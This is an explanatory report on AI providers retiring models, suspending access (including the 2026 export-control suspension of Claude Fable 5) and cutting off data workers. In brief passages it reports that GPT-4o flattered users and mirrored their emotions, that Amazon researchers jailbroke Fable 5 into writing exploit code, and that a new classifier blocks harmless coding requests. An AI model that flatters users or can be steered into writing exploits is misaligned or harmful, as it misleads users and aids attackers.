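xAI gave more notice the next time. On 2 September it announced that it would retire an image model, grok-imagine-image-quality, on 2 November and send its requests to a newer and cheaper one. That image model was itself the replacement to which xAI had redirected an older one in May. Customers who had simply accepted the May redirect therefore had their model changed twice in six months.

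### Gemini 2.5 and the moving shutdown date

Notice is less useful if the date keeps changing. Soracom (2026), which sells connectivity and software for networked devices, told its customers that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash would stop working in its product on 17 June 2026. It corrected this on 20 May because the models would remain available. Google then gave 16 October as the shutdown date. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that on 3 August Google removed that date and said it had not announced one.

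On 18 September Google restricted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to customers who had already used them. It said this would keep the service reliable for everybody, and that the models "are not deprecated" and would run "until further notice". On 2 November, 45 days later, it deprecated both. From 1 December it redirected requests for 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and those for 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and charged the new models' prices.

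Most customers gained time from these changes, since the models stayed available past both earlier dates. Firms that took the September statement as permission to stop preparing lost out, because they had 29 days to start again. On the forum where c-endo had complained, other developers objected to the newer models. One denied that they were as good, another feared higher prices, and several wrote that they still relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

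Model retirements can affect a firm before it launches, as Marián's post in the forum thread *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?* shows. Marián's team had built an application on Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was cheap. After a break in the project, the team discovered that the model would be discontinued in two months. The reply was that this was normal and that Gemini 2.5 Flash was the direct replacement. Anyone who switched to it in 2026 had to move again by December.

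### The disputes over GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o

In June 2025 OpenAI emailed developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview, one of its largest models, from the API on 14 July. VentureBeat (2025) reported many complaints on X. Ben Hyak, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop.AI, called the decision "tragic" and said GPT-4.5 was one of the two models he used most. Other users praised its tone and reliability, and one asked why OpenAI had released it at all.

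OpenAI replied that the email was a scheduled reminder. It had announced the retirement on 14 April, when it launched GPT-4.1, and had always presented GPT-4.5 as an experiment. It also kept the model in ChatGPT, so only developers who had built on the API lost access. OpenAI gave 91 days' notice, which is generous for a preview under its current rules. But the surprise in June suggests that the April announcement had not reached many developers, and a team that first learned of the shutdown from the reminder had less than a month to switch models.

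OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT in August 2025 caused a much larger dispute, mostly involving consumers. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had relied on GPT-4o for work and others for companionship, and a few regarded it as a romantic partner. OpenAI restored it for paying users and promised substantial notice before any future removal, according to a November report by VentureBeat (2025).

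The same report covered OpenAI's next step, retiring chatgpt-4o-latest, the chat version of GPT-4o offered to developers. OpenAI gave 91 days' notice and told VentureBeat that few developers still used the model. Other versions of GPT-4o stayed in the API. The replacement cost no more, so most developers could expect a routine move, though VentureBeat thought applications needing very fast answers might require extra tuning.

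OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Model Radar reports about two weeks' notice for OpenAI's retirements that month. OpenAI's records show 87 and 91 days' notice for the two models it removed from the API in February, so the two-week figure can be right only for ChatGPT. If it is, the users who had campaigned hardest got far less notice than developers, despite the promise of substantial notice.

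The ChatGPT date also confused at least one business customer. Patel (2026), who ran a product on Microsoft's Azure, asked on a Microsoft help forum whether the models were being retired there too, because the product had to switch "before my prod goes down". The answer was that Azure had its own date, 31 March.

There was also an argument for retiring GPT-4o sooner. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and argued that its tendency to flatter users and mirror their emotions was unsafe. On that view, the strength of the campaign to keep the model was a symptom of the problem. A duty to keep old models running would need an exception for unsafe models, but the provider would be judging its own safety claim unless somebody else reviewed it.

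### The Assistants API shutdown of August 2026

OpenAI gave developers a year's notice before retiring the Assistants API, which let them build assistants and have OpenAI store the conversations. It notified them on 26 August 2025 and shut the API down on 26 August 2026. It offered a migration guide and two replacements, the Responses API and the Conversations API, and described the Responses API as easier to use.

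Kilo complained that there was no automated way to move. Developers had to export each thread and rebuild it in the new format, and by Kilo's account any conversation they failed to export is effectively gone. Kilo sells software that makes it easy to change models, so it profits from fear of such losses. But its complaint is about the stored data, while OpenAI's guide covers moving the integration.

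On the same day Zapier, a service that connects business applications, withdrew the steps that used the Assistants API. Small businesses that had never thought of themselves as OpenAI's customers found that their automations had stopped. Such businesses depend on the intermediary to pass on the provider's warning, and some intermediaries do. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, published by Make, another automation service, told users which of their workflows would fail and which Claude models to choose instead. Users still had to make the changes themselves, in whatever remained of Anthropic's 62 days' notice when Make's warning reached them.

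### What the terms allow

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their notice periods on documentation pages, which they can edit. Their contracts protect customers less. Under the OpenAI agreement described earlier, a customer whose service becomes materially worse may terminate. Anthropic's standard terms let Anthropic end the whole relationship on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a single model. If either company broke its published promise, a customer would have to show that the page was legally binding, and even then could generally recover no more than a year's fees.

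Google Cloud sells the Gemini models to businesses. According to its *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations*, the "Discontinuation of Services" section of its terms sets the minimum time a deprecated service must remain available. This applies only to the services listed there, so customers have to check whether their model is among them. For its stable Gemini models, Google Cloud commits to announcing a retirement date once the next stable version is out, and it blocks new access a month before that date.

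Microsoft can shorten the notice in an emergency if it finds a security or compliance problem in a model. OpenAI also makes an exception for safety or compliance, but promises as much notice as is reasonably possible. Through its sales team, OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to a customer that wants to keep using a model after its shutdown. A large company might find that worthwhile, but the property firm probably could not afford it.

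### A worked example: sixty prompts

A hypothetical firm has sixty prompts in its product, many more than the property firm. Each needs three hours of retesting and repair to work properly on a new model, or 180 hours in all. The firm's one engineer can spend 20 hours a week on this, so the move takes nine weeks. If the engineer starts on the day the provider announces the retirement, the disruption lasts nine weeks minus the notice period. There is no disruption if the notice is at least nine weeks.

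| Notice | Prompts ready at shutdown | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days (xAI, May 2026) | 8 of 60 | 7.7 weeks |
| 14 days (Gemini 4 Argon) | 13 of 60 | 7 weeks |
| 29 days (Gemini 2.5) | 27 of 60 | 4.9 weeks |
| 60 days (Anthropic's minimum) | 57 of 60 | 0.4 weeks |
| 6 months (OpenAI's minimum) | 60 of 60 | None |

The disruption depends on how the provider ends the model. If requests to the old model fail, features that rely on unrepaired prompts stop working until those prompts are repaired. If the provider redirects the requests to another model, the features keep running, perhaps badly, and the firm learns from its customers which ones need attention. A sensible engineer would repair the most valuable prompts first, so eight finished prompts might protect much more than an eighth of the firm's income.

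Anthropic's 60 days almost cover the work if nothing else goes wrong. If the firm misses the email for two weeks, the disruption rises to about two and a half weeks. With OpenAI's six months, the engineer could start three months late and still finish comfortably. A firm that could afford to put the engineer on the task full time would finish in four and a half weeks, so even nine days' notice would leave only about three weeks of disruption.

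Three hours per prompt is an assumption, and real effort varies widely. At one hour each, the move takes three weeks, so 60 days' notice is ample and 29 days is enough. Kim counted lines of code, not hours, but the much higher counts for fine-tuned models suggest that a firm using one could easily need more than nine weeks.

The amount of work depends on how often a firm has to move, and longer notice does not reduce it. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it fourteen months later. A firm that made a nine-week move every fourteen months would spend about 15% of its engineer's available hours on moving. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash customers eight weeks after the model's release, so a firm that began a nine-week move to it on release day would still have had a week of work left.

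## Sudden suspensions: a government order in June 2026, and closed accounts

Customers learn of a suspension when requests stop working or an email arrives, whereas a model's retirement comes with a date, even if the provider announces it late or moves it. In June 2026, every user of Anthropic's two newest models lost access this way after an order from the US government. Individual businesses also lost access this way that year, when Anthropic closed their accounts because it suspected them of breaking its rules.

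### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company announced the same day that it was switching both models off for everyone, and apologised (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models kept working. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) cites reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply.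 According to a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known time the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

The directive did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred security professionals made a similar point in an open letter.

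### Why a ban on foreigners stopped the service for everyone

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the general shutdown: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. A payment card shows where a customer banks, which is weak evidence of nationality.

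The problem is worse for access through an API. If the property firm's tool had run on Fable 5, Anthropic would have received a request from the firm and had no way of knowing which estate agent made it. Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls could reach such indirect use, including internal tools and autonomous agents that pass prompts to the model. They could also cover "deemed exports", where a company gives a foreign employee access without anything leaving the country. An American firm with only American customers might therefore have had to check its own staff.

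Resellers' customers lost access too. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the models for "all users in all regions", the broadcaster LBC reported.

The government could narrow the suspension once it had a short list of organisations to consider. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic could not have narrowed the suspension of Fable 5 on the night of the order unless it already held proof of nationality for its users, who by its count numbered in the hundreds of millions. Most customers would probably think proving their nationality was a lot to ask for protection against a rare event.

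### What customers lost, and what they said

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Few firms could have rebuilt a product around it in that time, and those that had only changed the model's name in their code could change it back to Claude Opus 4.8. Firms whose software automatically adopts a provider's newest model were more exposed, since they might have moved to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. Greenberg Traurig told clients to look for software set up this way, and warned that switching to another model might require new checks on data handling and promises to customers.

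Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a security consultant and former deputy national cyber director, said many of them were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She thought the suspension left them less time to prepare before attackers caught up. A ban on foreign nationals would also split teams, because security companies employ people from many countries.

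Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter. The signatories sent it on 14 June to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Press counts range from more than a hundred to nearly 150 signatures, and the signatories include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and executives from Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that other models, some of them Chinese, could do what had alarmed officials. They asked for a transparent process based on data.

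Some opponents of the ban still accepted that the government should be able to impose one. Josh Kamdjou, founder of the email security company Sublime Security, saw no need to restrict Mythos yet but thought later models might warrant it. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair process set out in statute. The customers' complaint was with the government, and Anthropic wanted the same outcome they did, which is unusual in a dispute over lost access.

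### How access returned, and who got money back

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* puts the suspension at 19 days. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised them only that it would work as quickly as possible to restore their access.

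It is hard to know how much the letter contributed. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and repair security risks, and to contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, and it blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

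The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It sends these to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A firm that sells code review would have noticed the difference. Stamos had told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". That was an exaggeration, but Anthropic now blocks the technique in Amazon's report, even though it described that technique as routine defensive work.

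Compensation went mainly to individual subscribers. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reports prorated refunds for people who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. Subscribers therefore had to give up the whole plan, including the models that still worked, to get any money back. 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), a Chinese report, adds that some people received the offer by email while others had to ask for it in a support chat, and that many who had paid $220 could recover only half. This was still more than most customers could normally expect, since ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, a third-party summary of the consumer terms, describes fees as generally non-refundable.

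Subscribers who stayed could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would then have to pay for it separately. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back* noted that this gave them fewer included days than Anthropic had first offered. The company later extended the period to 12 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

API customers pay by use, so they paid nothing for a model they could not reach. Neither of Anthropic's two announcements offered compensation for lost business. Suppose the property firm had depended on Fable 5 and had no substitute. Over nineteen days it would have lost about €47,000 in income, while the fees it pays would normally come to about €1,560. A refund of that amount would have covered about a thirtieth of the loss.

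### Belo: fifteen hours in April 2026

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic closed the Claude accounts of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. More than 60 employees lost the tool they worked with, its connections to other software and their conversation histories. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces Anthropic's email. In it, Anthropic said that automated systems had detected many signals "which violate our Usage Policy" and that its team had reviewed them. The email did not identify the rule that Belo had broken or what anyone there had done.

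Belo could appeal by filling in a Google Form. Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, posted the email on X, where it spread quickly, and Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours. Molina wrote that the suspension had apparently been a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) could not establish whether Anthropic restored the accounts because of the appeal or the bad publicity.

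If Molina is right, both the automated system and the people who checked it missed the mistake. That matters for how appeals are designed, because a provider can truthfully promise that a human reviews each closure and still close the wrong account.

Many commenters blamed Belo for relying on one provider. Molina drew a similar lesson but noted that a company using two AI services has to train its staff on both, and its conversation histories end up split between them. Tom's Hardware added that losing access to Amazon's cloud or a login service could have stopped the company in the same way.

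### An agricultural firm, and others who waited

Later that month an American agricultural technology company also suddenly lost access, though this drew less attention. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, an employee using the name alpinisme wrote that about 70 colleagues woke up on a Monday to emails saying Anthropic had suspended their accounts. (index.vn's *Anthropic suspends all 110 company accounts without warning* gives a higher number.) Each email invited its recipient to appeal individually, so for a while everyone thought they had done something wrong.

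The company did not know what had triggered the closure. Its staff's work involved discussing fertiliser and satellite positioning, and alpinisme wondered whether either subject had looked suspicious. The company submitted the form, contacted Anthropic through several other channels and wrote to an employee who had replied to Molina, but had heard nothing a day and a half later.

Anthropic had closed the company's team subscription but not its separate API account, so the API keys still worked. Anthropic sent a renewal bill for the account the day after the suspension, but the administrators could not see the usage or the charges because Anthropic had also blocked their email addresses. A product built on the API would have kept running while its makers had no access to the account's controls.

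In another case, Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger for "suspicious" activity. Steinberger created OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. Anthropic restored the account within hours, after the suspension drew public attention, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which cites TechCrunch.

Google's users have similar complaints. In the forum thread *Antigravity / Gemini Code Assist Disabled (403 ToS Violation)*, one person reported losing three of Google's coding tools in early March 2026 over an alleged breach of its terms. Despite several appeals, that user was still suspended in April. The thread doesn't show that any of the posters were businesses.

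Belo and Steinberger had an audience and got their accounts back within a day. The agricultural firm and the Google user had little or no audience and waited longer. Four cases can't prove that publicity made the difference, or show how often providers close accounts by mistake. Customers who quietly won their appeals had no reason to post about them, and many who lose accounts have presumably broken the rules.

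### What the contracts allow

Anthropic's standard commercial terms, in the November 2026 version described earlier, would allow both kinds of suspension. They let it stop service at once where the law forbids it, and suspend an account on a suspected breach without first proving one. Because of the 45-day settlement period, Belo could not have started arbitration under those terms until early June, about six weeks after it got its accounts back.

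OpenAI's services agreement is more lenient toward a customer accused of breaking the rules, at least when OpenAI wants to end the contract, because it gives the customer thirty days to fix a serious breach. A business could use that time to remove an employee who had misused the service, and so keep the contract. Someone who builds a GPT alone gets no such chance when OpenAI takes it down.

Both companies' business terms cap damages, which leaves customers little to sue for. If each of Belo's 60 accounts had cost $25 a month, the cap would be $18,000. Few companies would hire a lawyer over that amount, so in practice the form is the only remedy.

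Providers can also shut out whole groups of customers by changing their own rules. *When Your AI Provider Says No* (2026), by OmbuLabs, a software company that examined its own dependence on AI, gives two examples, neither involving misuse by the customers. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in countries it does not support about two weeks' notice that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to companies that are more than half owned by entities based in places such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate.

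A user posting as Amir6 reports in *None-US Claude users* that three emails arrived in the same minute on 17 June 2026, citing "suspicious signals" that the account might be in an unsupported country. Anthropic closed the account and refunded the month's subscription and unused credits. Amir6 had paid for Claude for more than two years, mostly for business planning and research. Amir6 suspected that using Fable 5 had drawn attention to the account, but only the timing supports this.

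### What a provider can owe without notice

A duty of notice could not have helped Fable 5's customers, because the order took effect immediately and keeping the model running for another week would have broken the law. Any such duty would need an exception for orders like this one and for urgent safety risks. If somebody is using an account to break into a hospital's computers, a week's notice would give them another week to do it.

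These exceptions are about timing, so a provider can still explain itself afterwards. Anthropic published what it knew about the order on the day it arrived, including the hour it was received, why everybody was cut off and which models still worked. It published a full timeline eighteen days later. Belo had a much smaller problem but learned only that it had broken some part of a long policy.

Providers have a fair reason to say little about closures, because a detailed explanation helps people who really are abusing the service avoid detection next time. But a provider could name the rule and the user concerned without describing the signals that led to the closure. For the agricultural firm, even "one user, chemical safety" would have been enough to start an internal investigation. In a few areas, such as weapons, naming the rule and the user might reveal too much, and the customer would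 have to rely on a reviewer who can see the evidence.

That reviewer needs some distance from the original decision. After the June order, only the government could restore access, and Anthropic argued the customers' case because it was losing sales too. When Anthropic itself closes an account, it both makes the accusation and rules on it. Its staff had apparently already approved Belo's closure, so the same team reviewing the same signals might well have reached the same decision. A better review would be done by somebody else and would consider the customer's side. Laws on platform work already require human review of some decisions to close a worker's account.

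The obvious objection is cost. Providers close accounts in large numbers, many presumably created for fraud, and reviewing each one carefully would cost more than most of their holders ever paid. But a provider could reasonably give priority to established organisations, since a company with 70 paying users and a billing history is easy to tell apart from an anonymous account opened the day before.

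In most cases, the exception for urgent risks also doesn't justify cutting off a whole company. Under the June order, Anthropic had no practical way to cut off only some users. When it closes a customer's account, it can usually block a single employee instead while it investigates, and its treatment of the agricultural firm's two accounts suggests that it can separate products as well. It could also stop a customer from sending new requests while still letting administrators download old conversations and see their bills. Belo's staff would still have lost a working day, but they would have kept their records.

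## Data workers: people paid by the task to train AI models

An AI company has a contract with a business customer whose account it closes, but it usually has none with the data workers who help train its models, although its decisions can end their work. It buys that work from contractor firms, which recruit the workers, check what they produce and pay them by the task or by the hour.

### From the AI company to the worker

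Scale AI, based in San Francisco, is one of the best-known contractor firms and runs two platforms for workers, Outlier and Remotasks. Its rivals include Surge AI, GlobalLogic, the Australian company Appen, and Mercor, which started as a recruitment service. Scale took on some of its Californian workers through another company, the staffing firm HireArt. Scale, Surge and Mercor treat their data workers as self-employed contractors. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, employs its workers there.

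The contractor firms sell to many of the same customers. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as Mercor's customers. *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) names Meta and OpenAI as Surge's clients, and *Google Cancels Contract With Search Quality Rating And AI Data Company* (MediaPost) lists Meta among Appen's. A person who signs up with both Mercor and Surge to spread the risk may therefore depend on Meta for both sources of work. The worker may never find out, because contractor firms commonly give projects codenames and refer to the AI company only as "the client".

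The AI company decides how much work there is, since it orders each project and can pause or cancel it. The contractor firm decides who gets the tasks, what they pay and whose account to close, but the price the AI company pays limits how much the firm can pay workers. For example, Appen earned $82.8 million from Google in its 2023 financial year, at a gross margin of 26% (*Customer update and FY23 preliminary results*, 2024). About $61 million went on the direct cost of the work, presumably mostly pay, which left $21.5 million for everything else. If all the direct cost was pay, a 35% rise would have used up the whole margin.

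### How many people, and what they earn

Counts of data workers are rough. MediaPost reported in 2024 that Google worked with about 16,000 outside raters, who judge how useful its search results are. A lawsuit against Mercor concerns more than 30,000 people. Scale advertises a pool of more than 700,000 graduates, which presumably includes many who signed up and rarely work.

Pay varies even more. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 data workers in the United States. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond.

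The median worker in the survey had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year if the work is steady. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who works the median 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

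Figures on how much of a worker's income comes from one platform are much harder to find. A person who spends 37 hours a week working and waiting has little time for another job, but those hours may be spread over several platforms. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* describes people Amazon had shut out of Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks. One of them, Krista Pawloski, said the work had changed over the years "from extra income, to primary income". Some could not withdraw money they had earned or get the records they needed for their tax returns. The total number of data workers is a poor guide to how many are economically dependent, because it includes people such as lawyers who train models at $400 an hour and may have a practice to go back to.

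### Google leaves Appen, January 2024

On Saturday 20 January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract after a strategic review. All of Appen's projects for Google would stop by 19 March, 59 days later. Appen told the Australian stock exchange that Monday that it had not known about the decision beforehand. Google had provided about a third of Appen's revenue, according to MediaPost, so Appen was dependent too. Three weeks later, Appen's *Update on cost management* (2024) announced further cuts to make up for the loss.

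Google gave Appen 59 days' notice that it was ending their contract, about as much as Anthropic gives before it retires a model. Appen's workers benefited from the notice only if Appen told them promptly, much as Zapier's customers relied on Zapier to pass on OpenAI's warnings. The number who lost work is uncertain, because Google's figure of 16,000 covers all its raters, not only Appen's. Raters paid by the task normally have no claim to compensation when the tasks run out.

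### Remotasks leaves Kenya, March 2024

Workers for Remotasks in Kenya had a few days' notice at most. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) reproduces an email from the platform announcing that it would stop operating in their location "effective March 8, 2024". Some workers said they received it the week before the site blocked them. Kenyans.co.ke's *Remotasks Website Suddenly Goes Offline Sparking Fears Among Kenyans* (2024) reports that many were sharing the email on 12 March, and that thousands of young people depended on the site for their livelihoods. Scale also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month, as Gold reported for Computerworld, citing the news site Rest of World.

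Remotasks's email announcing its departure from Kenya gave no specific reason and promised to pay workers for completed tasks, according to Wanga (2024) in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*. But workers writing for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers report on their own jobs, say the payment service AirTM froze accounts in the weeks before the closure over claims that their holders had obtained Remotasks money improperly. They say AirTM then sent the money back to Remotasks. The Oversight Lab, which advises Kenyan data workers, also said that many had lost wages they had earned, according to HapaKenya's *The Oversight Lab blasts Meta, Sama following 1,108 layoffs in Kenya* (2026).

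Some of those freezes may have been justified, since task platforms attract fraud. But workers who had lost access to the site, and with it their task records, would have struggled to prove that they had earned the money honestly. Scale appears to have decided to leave Kenya without a client forcing it to, so a duty that bound only AI companies would not have helped these workers.

### Meta's deal with Scale AI, June 2025

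In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive, which left Scale's other clients with a supplier partly owned by a competitor. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first indicated that the company would keep working with Scale. Within about a week, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported the opposite. Scale seemed to be losing a customer over its new part-owner, much as Windsurf had lost its supplier over a prospective owner.

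An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the company had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that Scale lacked the expertise needed for newer kinds of models. Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been going on for months, so Meta's investment may have mattered less than the timing suggests.

On 16 July Scale cut 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and said it would stop working with 500 contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* (2025) reports that the employees would receive severance pay. Scale's spokesperson said the cuts would make the data business faster, and its interim chief executive blamed changes in demand. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, noted reports that Scale had been losing customers since the Meta deal. Both explanations could be true, since losing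 customers is a change in demand.

### Mercor's Meta projects, November 2025 and April 2026

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told thousands of people that a Meta project codenamed Musen was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor had told them it would run until the end of the year, Business Insider reported. Mercor soon offered them similar work on a new project, Nova, for $16 an hour instead of $21, according to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025).

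A person working 29 hours a week would have earned $145 less a week on Nova, or about $1,000 less by the end of December. Those who refused the new rate lost the work. Ending one project and opening a similar one is an effective way to cut pay without negotiating. It is unclear whether Meta wanted a cheaper project or Mercor wanted a larger margin, and workers had no way of knowing which company to complain to.

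The second stoppage followed a security breach. Mercor confirmed on 31 March 2026 that an attack had affected its systems, and Meta paused its projects there. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that contractors on those projects could not log hours until the work resumed, if it did. OpenAI kept its own Mercor projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Two people doing similar work for Mercor could therefore have earned their usual pay or nothing, depending on which client their project was for.

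Meta had a good reason to stop quickly, because continuing might have exposed more of its secrets. A duty of notice would need an exception here, as it would for urgent suspensions of customer accounts. But paying the workers for a week or two of the pause would not have put any data at risk, and they had not caused the breach.

### Sama's Nairobi office, April 2026

Sama announced on 16 April 2026 that it was laying off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta was ending a large contract for content and data annotation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. allAfrica's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Staff After Meta Contract Exit* reports that Sama had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work there. The workers had six days' notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm* (2026).

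These workers had more legal protection than those on Remotasks or Musen because they were employees. Sama issued its notices under section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which regulates notice and severance pay for redundancies. The Oversight Lab was advising the workers on their options soon afterwards.

Meta paused its work with Sama in March, before ending the contract, after allegations that workers had to watch private footage from its Ray-Ban smart glasses, including people in bathrooms. Sama said the contract ended because of changes in its client's programmes, but HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract Kenya amid legal turmoil, privacy scandals* (2026) suggested that legal and regulatory pressure may have contributed. If the allegations prompted Meta to leave, people lost their jobs because somebody objected to what the work required, which would give workers elsewhere who heard about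 it a reason to keep quiet.

### Lawsuits over employee status and unpaid time

In the United States, data workers have mostly sued the contractor firms, arguing that the law should treat the workers as employees. Steve McKinney, a former worker for Scale, brought a class action in San Francisco in December 2024 against Scale, HireArt and senior executives. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour but used software to reduce or deny payment. He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked pay when tasks took longer than it had estimated, and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice.

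California's "ABC test" presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Scale has difficulty with the second condition, however flexible its workers' hours are, because it makes its money by selling the training data they produce.

*Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that the court gave preliminary approval to a settlement covering people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 people shared the money, each would get $1,250 before legal costs. Scale denies liability, and because the case settled without a verdict, it does not establish that data workers are employees.

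Other cases are at earlier stages. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the firm's suits against Scale and, in May 2025, against Surge. Workers told the firm about unpaid training, tasks that paid nothing if they missed a time limit, and automated decisions about their work and income that they could not appeal. The suit against Mercor, *White v. Mercor*, began in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to private arbitration. Arbitration would probably stop the workers from suing as a group, and few would find it worthwhile to pursue a few hundred dollars alone.

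Regulators have done less. The US Labor Department investigated Scale, HireArt and the freelancing platform Upwork from at least August 2024 but dropped the inquiry as the Trump administration loosened enforcement on contract work, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI labor lawsuit Department of Labor drops its investigation*. In Europe, the privacy group noyb filed five data protection complaints over Outlier on 27 October 2026 (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*).

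Winning employee status would help data workers most with pay. In California it brings a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of expenses, but no right to another project when the current one ends. It could also bring notice of layoffs, because the federal WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. But the law counts layoffs by workplace, so it would be hard to apply to thousands of people working from home.

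### The contractor firms' defence

Scale describes its work as "flexible work opportunities" and says feedback from its workers is overwhelmingly positive. The union's survey also found that data workers value flexible, accessible work. But a firm can let people choose their hours and still pay them for training, give reasons for closing an account and warn them before a project ends.

Contractor firms can also point out that their workers are free to use several platforms. This is a good answer for specialists with scarce skills, but a weaker one for general raters, because several platforms may run short of tasks in the same month when Meta reduces its spending.

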